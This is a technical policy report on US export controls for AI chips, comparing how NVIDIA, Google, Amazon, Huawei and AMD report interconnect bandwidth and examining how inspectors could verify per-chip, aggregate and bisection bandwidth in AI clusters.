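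A limit on the total bandwidth of an eight-chip server would have worked no better than the per-chip cap. NVIDIA could have met it with the same redesign, because cutting each chip's links by a third cuts the server's total by a third. A limit on bandwidth per unit of compute, set at the A100's level and applied only to chips that also met the computing condition, would have been worse. The A100 has 1.9 bytes of fast-link bandwidth per thousand 16-bit operations and the H100 has 0.9, so NVIDIA could have sold China the H100 unchanged. Bisection bandwidth was not an option, because a single chip has none.

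The episode does show one fault in the unit. Because the rule limited the total bandwidth over all links, NVIDIA could choose which links to slow. It slowed only the links inside the server and left the PCIe connection alone, so each H800 could still use a full-speed 50 GB/s network port. The speed of this kind of link mattered a great deal in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Separate limits for the fast links and the path to the network would have given NVIDIA less choice, although it could still have increased the chip's computing speed.

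### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

Once the rule no longer tested bandwidth, NVIDIA kept bandwidth high and cut processing speed instead. The H20 has the H100's full 900 GB/s of fast links and more memory bandwidth, about 4,000 GB/s compared with the H100's 3,350. But it performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's speed. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, one of the lower thresholds in the 2023 rule. Another threshold, a TPP of 1,600, applies only to chips with a performance density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9.

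It takes nearly seven H20s to match the 16-bit speed of one H800. Together, those H20s have about 15 times the link bandwidth of the H800, so they should be less likely to wait for data. H20s are also well suited to running models, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing speed.

The government stopped these sales in April 2025. NVIDIA disclosed in a securities filing that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to the filing, officials were concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. NVIDIA expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter.

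As NVIDIA described it, this requirement brought back a cap on link bandwidth and corrected the 2022 rule's use of "and". Read literally, it required a licence for any chip with the H20's link rate, even one with slow memory and processors. But the filing defined the threshold only by reference to the H20 and didn't explain what "combination" meant. An engineer couldn't have told from the filing whether a chip with 80% of the H20's link bandwidth and 90% of its memory bandwidth needed a licence. In July NVIDIA said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences for the H20.

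### A figure to declare

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some stronger chips easier to sell to China. From 15 January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

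There is some reason to choose memory bandwidth as the second limit. In the simulations by Tithi and colleagues, memory bandwidth seems to have affected the 1.8-trillion-parameter model's training speed at least as much as scale-up bandwidth did, although the two results come from different simulated networks.

The January rule doesn't limit link bandwidth. A chip with the H200's processors and memory but four times its link bandwidth would still be below both thresholds. However, the exporter must declare the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", TPP, memory bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change in these specifications since the model came out. An official could therefore refuse the chip with faster links, but the rule doesn't define what rate would be too high.

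This time BIS gave the kind of definition the commenter had wanted. Interconnect bandwidth is "the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of the IC's inputs and outputs" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip). The definition explicitly includes connections over a system peripheral bus, such as PCIe, and excludes "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package". The declared figure for an H200 should therefore be about 1,028 GB/s, rather than the 900 GB/s that NVIDIA advertises for its fast links.

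The exclusion of links within a package could become important. NVIDIA's B200 has two large pieces of silicon in one package, joined by a 10,000 GB/s connection. If each piece counts as an integrated circuit, the definition excludes that connection, although it carries more than five times as much as all of the B200's fast links to other chips combined. A maker could keep traffic out of the declared figure by putting more pieces in each package. Under the January rule, TPP would limit this because it rises with every piece of computing silicon in the package, but a cap that used this definition alone would not have that limit.

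The 2022 rule ignored all traffic to volatile memory, so two chips could in principle have exchanged data through a shared pool of memory without adding to their transfer rate. The January rule requires exporters to count traffic between the chip and DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, in either the memory figure or the interconnect figure. But only the memory figure has a limit, which is 6,500 GB/s. If a chip reaches some of its memory over an interconnect, the exporter can stay under that limit by counting that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth.

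The definition also keeps the main fault of the 2022 unit, since it adds fast links and the path to the network together.

### Testing before export

Under the January rule, an independent laboratory must confirm the declared figures before every shipment leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. It then certifies that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are at or below the declared values. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

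This is a clear improvement on the brochure, and it shows that regulators think an outsider can measure per-chip link bandwidth, at least with the chip on a test bench and the maker's declaration available. But the rule doesn't prescribe a test method or sample size. Interconnect bandwidth is the hardest of the four figures to test in full, because the laboratory has to connect the chip to others that can send and receive data fast enough, and use every link at once.

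Showing that a chip can't exceed a rate is also harder than showing that it reaches one. Suppose a maker disables half of a chip's links in software and declares the lower rate. A laboratory that only runs the chip will measure that rate and could certify it, and the buyer might later turn the other links back on. The 2022 rule dealt with this by covering chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate. The January definition doesn't include those words, so a careful laboratory would also have to check for disabled links.

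The January rule's limit on quantity does more to prevent a repeat of the H800. The total TPP of a product shipped to China can be no more than half the total that American customers have received of the same product, so none of a version made only for China could be shipped. According to the rule's summary, the policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A chipmaker therefore has little to gain from designing a chip around the limits, although it still might if the American market for that chip were large enough.

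### Counting across linked data centres

All of these rules applied to chips that crossed a border. A Chinese company could still rent American chips in another country, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned about rented computing, and BIS replied that it shared the concern.

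The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The purpose is to keep those companies from training advanced models on rented chips. Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

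According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a significant amount is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across "linked data centers". That is about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the computing speed of the H800 cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

The total TPP is easy to calculate because anyone with a list of the chips can add up their scores without knowing how the machines are connected. But this means that, inside one data centre, 760 chips on a fast network count the same as 760 chips that never exchange data, although only the first group could train a large model together.

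The connection does matter when chips are in different places. Suppose an operator has 400 H200s in each of two data centres. Each site has about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million, so the operator needs to know whether the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Neither this description nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary specifies a bandwidth for the link, although earlier US definitions of a computing cluster specified one in gigabits per second.

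A bandwidth threshold suited to normal training would miss low-communication methods such as DiLoCo. Under a description by function, two data centres that train a model this way could count as linked however slow their connection is, because they share resources and repeatedly copy parameters to each other.

The description could also be too broad or too narrow. Cloud companies commonly balance customers' requests between sites and keep copies of data at several sites, which could make the sites "linked" even if no customer trains a model across two of them. Operators might also argue that two sites don't form a unified whole if they share a training run but balance no other work. A bandwidth threshold would settle such cases more predictably, but it would have to be very low to cover DiLoCo, and would then include nearly every pair of modern data centres.

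Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing they provide to customers from the affected countries separate from their other computing. It also names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as main points for industry comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

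## Do chip makers report bandwidth in comparable terms?

The January 2026 export rule gives exporters one definition of interconnect bandwidth, but chip makers follow their own conventions in their published specifications. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Huawei all give a rate per chip for their fast links. Only Google and Huawei state that the rate counts both directions, and Amazon gives three different rates for the same chip. Totals for a whole scale-up domain are less common, and none of the four gives a bisection bandwidth for the fast links of its current system. A regulator could use the per-chip figures, but only after several conversions, and mistakes in some of them can make the result wrong by a factor of two or eight.

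### The published figures

| System | Per-chip link bandwidth | Chips in the domain | Total for the domain | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3 TB/s | 72 | 216 TB/s | Switched |
| AMD MI355X server | 1.08 TB/s (calculated) | 8 | 8.6 TB/s (calculated) | A direct link between every pair |
| Google Ironwood | 1,200 GB/s | 9,216 | None given | 3D torus |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 2, 2.2 or 2.56 TB/s | 144 | None given | Two levels of switches |
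| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1.68 TB/s | 1,024 | 1.72 PB/s | None given for this size |

The first row comes from NVIDIA's current specifications for a rack of 72 Rubin chips. The third comes from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, which covers Google's seventh-generation AI chip. The last row describes Huawei's largest scale-up system, which fills 16 cabinets of 64 chips each.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives three different rates for Trainium3. *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists 2,048 GiB/s per chip, or about 2,200 GB/s. The product page, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, lists 2 TB/s, and AWS's description of the chip itself lists 2.56 TB/s. If AWS wrote "GiB" by mistake for "GB", the first two figures agree after rounding, and the third is exactly 1.25 times 2,048 GB/s. This server may leave a fifth of the chip's links unused, which would explain the difference,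 but this is only a guess.

The AMD figure is calculated from the speed of the links. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI MI350X and MI400 UALoE72 MI500 UAL256*, this generation's links use PCIe 5.0 circuits but run at 1.2 times the PCIe 5.0 speed. A PCIe 5.0 lane signals at 32 Gb/s, so a 16-lane link at the higher speed carries about 77 GB/s each way. A chip with one such link to each of the other seven chips has 538 GB/s each way, or 1.08 TB/s counting both directions.

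Some of these numbers have changed recently. NVIDIA's earlier technical account of the Rubin chip gave 3.6 TB/s, a fifth more than the current figure. An NVIDIA data sheet still in circulation in August 2026 listed the matching total of 260 TB/s per rack. The change could mean that the finished links are slower, or that NVIDIA now counts something different.

Huawei's system shrank much more. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) announced an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips and 16.3 PB/s. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) repeated those figures, but Huawei's product specifications now list a maximum of 1,024 chips and 1.72 PB/s. Total bandwidth fell by a factor of 9.5, while bandwidth per chip fell by only 16%.

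### What each number counts

| | NVIDIA | Google | Amazon | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Unstated for fast links | Two-way | Unstated | Two-way |
| Units | Bytes | Bytes for fast links, bits for the network | Bytes for fast links, bits for the network | Bytes |
| Signalling rate or usable rate | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Network ports | Separate figure | Separate figure | Separate figure, for the whole server | No figure |
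| One "chip" | A package with two compute dies | A package with two compute dies | A package with two compute dies | A package, apparently with one compute die |

NVIDIA labels its network port bandwidth as two-way but doesn't label the 3 TB/s figure. That figure almost certainly counts both directions too, because NVIDIA counted the H100's links that way and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes the earlier 3.6 TB/s figure as bi-directional. There is no equally good evidence on whether Trainium3's figure counts both directions.

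Even clearly labeled figures can be misleading. Google Cloud lists 1,200 GB/s of two-way bandwidth per Ironwood chip, but elsewhere in the same document it lists 200 GB/s of two-way bandwidth "per axis", which would give each chip in a three-axis torus only 600 GB/s. The two figures agree if 200 GB/s is the rate of a single link, since each chip has two links on every axis.

**Bits and bytes.** Press articles that confuse bits with bytes, an eightfold error, are easy to find. insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) gives Ironwood's bandwidth as 1.2 Tbps (terabits per second), but Google's documentation gives 1,200 GBps (gigabytes per second). The article also says Ironwood's rate is 1.5 times that of the previous chip, which was 800 GB/s, so bytes must be right.

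*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) says only that the next generation's training chip, TPU 8t, has twice Ironwood's scale-up bandwidth. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives the figure as 19.2 terabits per second, or 2,400 GB/s. This is exactly twice Ironwood's two-way figure, so it must also count both directions. A reader who assumed that a figure in bits was a one-way rate, as it usually is for network ports, would get twice the true one-way rate.

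A link's signalling rate includes error correction, addresses and other overhead, while its usable rate counts only the data itself. None of the four makers states which rate it publishes.

Figures for Huawei's older Ascend 910C chip may differ for this reason. Xu described the new chip's 2 TB/s as 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, which puts the 910C at 800 GB/s. *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, a newsletter article by Liao, gives 1,075,200 Gb/s for a system with 384 of those chips. That is 350 GB/s per chip, or 700 GB/s in both directions if the newsletter's figure is one-way. Overhead or rounding could explain the remaining gap.

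**Other ports.** Chip makers usually list network bandwidth separately from the fast links, but that figure may include more than the traffic between AI chips. NVIDIA lists 32.4 TB/s of networking for the NVL72. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists 28.8 TB/s for the rack's main network cards alone. The other 3.6 TB/s probably belongs to the BlueField processors, which NVIDIA puts in the same rack, partly to handle storage.

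Adding all of a chip's connections together would raise some makers' figures more than others. Ironwood's 100 Gb/s network connection would raise its link figure by about 2%. For Rubin, the network ports would add 15%, and the chip's share of the fast connection to the main processor would add another 30%, assuming that NVIDIA counts it in both directions. The US definition of interconnect bandwidth adds such connections together.

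**Chips, packages and dies.** A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component, which can hold several dies along with memory. Like NVIDIA's B200, Trainium3 has two compute dies in one package, according to 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. Google's programming tools show each Ironwood package as two devices, so a pod of 9,216 packages counts as 18,432 devices.

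NVIDIA has counted the same rack both ways, calling it the NVL144 for its dies and now the NVL72 for its packages. In the 2025 speech, Xu compared Huawei's planned system with the NVL144 and found 56.8 times as many chips and 62 times the bandwidth. By that count, each Huawei chip has 9% more bandwidth than an NVIDIA die. If we count packages in both systems, Huawei's has 114 times as many, each with about 55% of the bandwidth of an NVIDIA package.

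NVIDIA's current specifications give a third count, with 12 "chips" in a single Rubin GPU, including its memory, and 1,296 in the rack. Dividing 216 TB/s by 1,296 would give 167 GB/s per chip, so a cap has to define "chip".

### Converting the figures

The following steps turn a published figure into a one-way rate per package.

1. Choose the package as the unit, and count the packages in the domain. If the maker publishes only a total, divide it by this number.
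2. Keep the links that join packages within the scale-up domain. Record network ports and links to the main processor separately, and leave out links inside the package.
3. Convert to decimal gigabytes. Divide bits by eight, and multiply GiB by 1.074.
4. Halve a two-way rate. If the direction is unclear, look for a related figure whose direction is known. If there is none, carry both possible values forward.
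5. Record whether the result is a signalling rate or a usable rate. If the maker doesn't specify, mark it as unknown and don't guess the overhead.
6. Divide by the package's computing speed at a named number format, without sparsity.

In the last step, counting sparsity can change the result more than any difference in the links. AWS lists 671 trillion 16-bit operations per second for Trainium3 without sparsity and 2,517 trillion with it. Using the sparse figure would divide the ratio by 3.75.

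| Step | NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Huawei Atlas 950 | Google Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 216 TB/s for 72 packages | 1.72 PB/s for 1,024 packages | 1,200 GB/s per package |
| Rate per package | 3,000 GB/s | 1,680 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Direction | Two-way (inferred) | Two-way (stated) | Two-way (stated) |
| **One-way rate per package** | **1,500 GB/s** | **840 GB/s** | **600 GB/s** |
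| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 4,000 | 486 | 2,307 |
| Bytes per 1,000 16-bit operations | 0.38 | 1.73 | 0.26 |
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 17,500 | 919 | 4,614 |
| Bytes per 1,000 8-bit operations | 0.086 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

These ratios count one direction. Counted the same way, the H100's ratio is about 0.46 at 16 bits, half the two-way 0.91 given earlier. NVIDIA labels its Rubin speeds as dense, meaning without sparsity. Huawei and Google don't label theirs, so their speeds are assumed to be dense too in those two columns.

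Whether NVIDIA's or Google's chip has more bandwidth per operation depends on the number format. At 16 bits, NVIDIA's has about 1.4 times as much as Google's. At 8 bits, Google's has 1.5 times as much as NVIDIA's, because the speed of NVIDIA's Rubin rises more than fourfold between the two formats while that of Google's Ironwood only doubles. Huawei's lead over NVIDIA also grows, from 4.6 times at 16 bits to almost 11 times at 8 bits. A cap on the ratio would have to name a format, and each maker would clearly prefer one.

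The fourth step can't be completed for Trainium3. Its one-way rate could be as low as 1,000 GB/s, if the 2 TB/s is a two-way figure, or as high as 2,560 GB/s, if the largest figure is one-way. Under a cap of 1,500 GB/s, nobody could tell from AWS's public figures whether the chip was legal.

According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's annual cloud conference, Trainium4 will have twice the link bandwidth of Trainium3 and domains of up to 1,152 chips. Because the Trainium3 bandwidth figure is uncertain, the Trainium4 figure is too.

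### Are the totals independent measurements?

Most published totals are the per-chip rate multiplied by the number of chips. For the NVL72, 72 × 3 TB/s gives 216 TB/s, and the older total of 260 TB/s is 72 × 3.6 TB/s, rounded. Huawei's 1.72 PB/s is 1,024 × 1.68 TB/s. These matches help to check a figure, but they aren't new evidence of how fast the machine is.

The same arithmetic can clarify a vague statement. Xu said the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, would have twice as many interconnect ports as the 950, which could mean 4 TB/s per chip. But the planned system would have a total of 34 PB/s across 15,488 chips, or 2.2 TB/s per chip. That is only about 10% more than the 950's 2 TB/s, unless the total includes something else.

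Google's totals count only one direction. Google Cloud lists 102.4 TB/s of "all-reduce bandwidth" for a pod of 256 TPU v6e chips. Each chip has 800 GB/s of two-way bandwidth, or 400 GB/s each way, and the total is 256 × 400 GB/s. Despite the name, this isn't the speed of an all-reduce, in which each chip has to send almost twice the amount of data being summed. Comparing the total directly with NVIDIA's or Huawei's two-way totals would understate Google's bandwidth by half.

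A total also depends on which hardware it covers. Lockwood's notes list 260 TB/s of aggregate NVLink bandwidth for a group of eight NVL72 racks, which is the old total for one rack. The total for all eight would be 2,080 TB/s. A rule about scale-up domains should use the smaller figure because the fast links end at the edge of each rack, but a rule about aggregate bandwidth "per system" could arguably mean either.

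### Estimating bisection bandwidth

Bisection bandwidth is the least reported of the four units. Google published a figure of 24 TB/s for a pod of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, the machine that Jouppi and colleagues describe. It also published an "all-reduce bandwidth" of 1.1 PB/s, about 46 times as much. That ratio is close to the 48 that the torus formula gives for one-way aggregate bandwidth over one-way bisection bandwidth in a 16 × 16 × 16 torus, so the 24 TB/s is probably one-way as well.

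For current systems, an outsider has to work it out from the layout. All of the following estimates count one direction.

| System | Estimated bisection bandwidth | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 54 TB/s | The switches are non-blocking |
| AMD MI355X server | 1.2 TB/s | Every pair of chips has one 77 GB/s link |
| Google Ironwood, 9,216 chips | 77 TB/s | The pod is a 16 × 24 × 24 torus |
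| Huawei Atlas 950, 8,192-chip design | At most about 800 TB/s | Each of its 128 switches carries 100 Tb/s one way |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | No good estimate | The capacity between the two levels of switches is unknown |

The NVIDIA estimate is the safest. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* describes the network as non-blocking across all 72 chips, so half of the chips can send the other half 36 × 1.5 TB/s.

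In the AMD server, 16 links join the two groups of four chips. Each chip uses three of its seven links within its own group, so the server has 57% of the bisection bandwidth of a non-blocking switch with the same per-chip rate.

Ironwood's pod has 128 times as many chips as the NVIDIA rack and 51 times the one-way aggregate bandwidth, but only 1.4 times the bisection bandwidth. The bisection figure is an estimate for a pod of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, the closest to a cube that Google's standard blocks of 64 chips allow. A longer, thinner pod would have less bisection bandwidth.

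TPU 8t makes this problem worse. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that optical switches can connect TPU 8t chips in groups of any size or shape within a pod of 9,600. With links of 200 GB/s each way, a 20 × 20 × 24 torus has a bisection bandwidth of 160 TB/s, while an 8 × 20 × 60 torus has 64 TB/s. Google could honestly declare either figure, and twisting the wiring would change it again. For TPU v4, Google puts the theoretical gain from twisting at about 70% in a 4 × 4 × 8 group and 40% in a 4 × 8 × 8 group.

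The estimate for Huawei comes from Liao (2025), a Huawei presentation on the network (by a different Liao from the newsletter's). It shows 128 racks of 64 chips, with direct links inside each rack and one layer of 128 switches between racks. If half of the racks are on each side, at most half of the switches' capacity can cross in each direction, which is about 800 TB/s. Another way of halving the chips might cut through less bandwidth, so this is an upper limit, and it is a fifth of what a non-blocking network would provide. The estimate doesn't apply to the 1,024-chip version, which Huawei could have built with the same capacity per chip or with much more.

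A current wiring diagram isn't enough to determine the bisection bandwidth of every Trainium3 server. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* reports that Amazon plans to use three different switch designs over the product's life, so two servers with the same name could have different bandwidths.

Google publishes a current bisection figure, but it is for the scale-out network. In *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) give up to 47 petabits per second for 134,000 TPU 8t chips and call the network non-blocking. At the 400 Gb/s per chip that ITPro reports, a non-blocking network of this size would have a bisection bandwidth of 26.8 petabits per second each way, or 53.6 counting both directions. The published figure is too high for a one-way rate, so it probably counts both directions and is 12% lower than expected for another reason,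 perhaps because some ports are held in reserve. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives the figure in petabytes instead of petabits, which makes it eight times too large.

### What a standard declaration would need

Per-chip scale-up bandwidth is the most consistently reported measure. It is the only one that NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Huawei all publish for a current system, and the one-way rate is reasonably clear for three of them. Aggregate bandwidth also depends on the domain size, which can change quickly, as the Atlas 950 shows. Makers don't publish the ratio in these specifications, but anyone can calculate it once the link rate and number format are settled. Bisection bandwidth is the hardest to compare because it depends on switches and wiring that makers describe only in part.

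The remaining ambiguities are easy to fix, since every maker knows how its own links work. The table below lists the entries a declaration form would need. The last column gives the size of the error each entry would prevent, based on the cases above.

| Entry | What the maker would declare | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Model, number of packages, and compute dies in each | 2 times |
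| Fast links | Number of links, lanes per link, and one-way rate of each link in decimal GB/s | 2 times for direction, 8 times for bits |
| Type of rate | Both the signalling rate and the usable rate, with the message size used for the latter | Unknown |
| Other links | Separate one-way rates for network ports and links to the main processor | About 45% for Rubin |
| Computing speed | Dense speed at 16 bits and at 8 bits | 3.75 times for Trainium3 |
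| Domain | Largest number of packages that the fast links can join, and every layout the maker supports | 9.5 times for the Atlas 950's total |
| Switches | Number at each level, capacity between levels, and whether they can sum data | Up to 2 times for an all-reduce |
| Version | Date, hardware revision, and the reason for any change from earlier figures | 20% for Rubin |

The entry for fast links should cover every physical link, including any the maker has turned off. That would settle whether Trainium3's 2.56 TB/s figure describes the chip and its 2 TB/s figure describes the server, and stop a maker from declaring only the links that software currently allows.

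For the domain, the form should include the number of installed chips as well as active ones. Gupta and Mugazambi report that a pod of TPU 8i, Google's serving chip, has 36 groups of 32 chips, or 1,152 in total, of which up to 1,024 are active. A chip maker could reasonably give either number as the pod's size, and the installed count is 12.5% higher.

A maker could fill in the first five entries before selling a chip. If the chips are sold on their own, whoever assembles the cluster would have to declare the domain and switches actually built.

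## What can an inspector measure without the network's design?

An inspector can check a declared bandwidth in two ways. Counting the links and multiplying by their top rate gives an upper limit. Running a test gives a lower limit, because the network must have at least the bandwidth the test used. For per-chip and aggregate bandwidth, the two limits are usually close. For bisection bandwidth, they can be far apart unless the inspector also knows where each cable goes.

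*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include checks from outside the chip, such as measurements of power or network traffic.

### One chip on a test bench

An inspector needs the least access to measure per-chip link bandwidth, because they can take a sample chip out of the cluster. A fast link consists of lanes, each with its own transmitter and receiver. The inspector can count the lanes from the contacts on the package or an image of the silicon, then measure the rate of one lane. For example, forty lanes at 100 Gb/s provide 4,000 Gb/s, or 500 GB/s, in each direction.

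A count of physical lanes includes any that software has turned off, which a laboratory would miss if it only ran the chip. But 500 GB/s is an upper limit only if the lanes can't run faster than 100 Gb/s each. If the same circuits also work at 200 Gb/s, the limit is 1,000 GB/s.

In a transfer test, two chips send each other large blocks of data at the same time. This works well if a switch connects them, because one pair can then use all of a chip's links. It works badly if the chips are linked directly, as in AMD's MI355X server, where a test on two chips would use only one of each chip's seven links and measure at most 77 of its 538 GB/s. To measure the full bandwidth, the inspector would have to run all eight chips at once.

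Measured bandwidth also falls short of the listed rate. TPU v5e chips reached about 95% of their listed rate in the test described earlier, and DeepSeek's H800s reached about 80%. A measurement of 400 GB/s could therefore come from links listed at anywhere from about 420 to 500 GB/s.

To measure bandwidth per unit of compute, the inspector must also time a large calculation. The result is also a lower limit on the chip's computing speed, since no program keeps a chip perfectly busy. The measured ratio divides one lower limit by another, so it can be too high or too low.

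An inspector may also need to check whether the chip is what it appears to be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who might, for example, substitute a die inside the package. This is probably a smaller problem for a bandwidth cap than for secret-keeping hardware, because extra link bandwidth is useless without extra wires leaving the package.

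### Counting chips, ports and cables

For aggregate domain bandwidth, the inspector also has to count the chips in the scale-up domain, which means finding where the domain ends. Copper cabling makes this easier. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the reach of high-speed copper at three to five metres, so a domain wired only in copper can't extend far beyond a rack. If the fast links are optical, the inspector has to follow the fibres.

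An inspector can count lanes separately at the chips and at the switches. If a rack has 64 chips with 40 lanes each, its switches should use 2,560 lanes to connect them. Any additional cabled switch lanes need an explanation, because they may lead to chips outside the rack.

On optical links, the inspector can count transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light, and add up their rated speeds. Counting fibres is less reliable because the number per link varies. One kind of 400 Gb/s link described by Cankaya uses 16 fibres, while the links in Google's TPU pods send both directions through a single fibre. This total of rated speeds can go out of date quickly, since an operator can swap a module for a faster one if the port supports it.

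Supply records can reveal equipment that the operator didn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered facilities with only 15% of the chips. Public records are therefore much better at showing how many chips a company has than which hall those chips are in.

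Records of network parts are probably worse. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* describes an agreement to supply 800 Gb/s transceivers from December 2026 to December 2030 to a customer the supplier hasn't named. An inspector with the power to demand delivery notes could compare them with the modules in the hall, which an outsider with only press releases couldn't do.

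### Why bisection bandwidth needs a wiring map

A count of parts doesn't show which of them are connected. Geoffray (2008), in *Infiniband modular switches*, a message to a mailing list for cluster builders, quotes an example with 24-port switches. A builder can connect 12 machines to each switch and use the other 12 ports for links to the rest of the network, or connect 18 machines and use six links, or 20 machines and four links. Oversubscription, the ratio of machines to links, is 1:1, 3:1 or 5:1 respectively, although all 24 ports are in use in each case.

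A reference design, such as AMD's for clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 chips, would narrow this down, but only if the builder followed it.

Even with a complete map, finding the worst cut of an arbitrary network is computationally hard. Twenty chips can be split into equal halves in 92,378 ways, which a computer can check quickly. For 64 chips there are about 9 × 10¹⁷ ways, and for 1,024 chips the number has 307 digits. *Network Throughput Optimization via Error Correcting Codes* (2013) describes checking every split as practical for networks of a few dozen nodes. Faster approximate methods exist, but for arbitrary networks they can't guarantee an answer that stays within a fixed factor of the true minimum as the network grows.

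This is less of a problem in practice because most data centres use fat trees, according to *Revolutionizing Datacenter Networks via Reconfigurable Topologies* (2025), and a regular fat tree's bisection bandwidth can be calculated with a formula. Compliance is also easier to prove than a violation, since it takes only one halving whose links add up to less than the cap. The operator knows the design and can point out such a halving, and anyone with the map can check the addition. To prove a violation, the inspector has to show that every halving is above the cap.

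### Tests run from the chips

An all-to-all test can prove a violation without a map. Suppose every pair of chips exchanges data at a rate of at least r in each direction, all at the same time. By the all-to-all limit given earlier, r can be at most 4/n² times the bisection bandwidth B, so

B ≥ n²r/4

The inspector doesn't have to know where the worst halving is, or even what kind of network it is.

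The test can show that a cluster is over a cap, but not that it is under one. A low result may mean that the network has little capacity, but it may also mean that the routing is poor or that the operator slowed the network down for the day.

Routing alone can greatly reduce the bandwidth a network delivers. With static routing, all data between two given machines follows one fixed path, so two transfers can share a link while another link is idle. Hoefler, Schneider and Lumsdaine (2008), in *Multistage Switches are not Crossbars*, introduced "effective bisection bandwidth" to measure the bandwidth that remains after these conflicts. The usual test pairs the machines at random, has all pairs exchange data at once, and averages the result over many pairings. In their simulations of large production clusters, networks with full bisection bandwidth typically delivered 55% to 60% of it.

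In a later paper listed on Hoefler's publications page, changing only the routing raised effective bisection bandwidth by 40% on a cluster of 724 machines. An operator could likewise change the routing to lower the bandwidth before an inspection, then change it back afterwards.

Newer networks should come closer to their rated capacity because adaptive routing can steer traffic around busy links. Undated lecture slides by Bhatele describe static routing as the norm on fat trees "until recently", with adaptive routing just coming into use. On a Slim Fly, a layout with very short paths between switches, *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) measured about 75% of the theoretical optimum. Its all-to-all results were markedly better when the participating machines were chosen at random than when the network was filled in order.

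The average bandwidth over random pairings can hide a bottleneck. If 1,024 chips are split into two non-blocking networks of 512 with no connection between them, the bisection bandwidth is zero, but about half of the random pairs are in the same network and run at full speed. The average is therefore about 50% of the full rate, not far below what Hoefler and colleagues found for networks with full bisection bandwidth. An inspector should record the bandwidth of the slowest pairs as well as the average.

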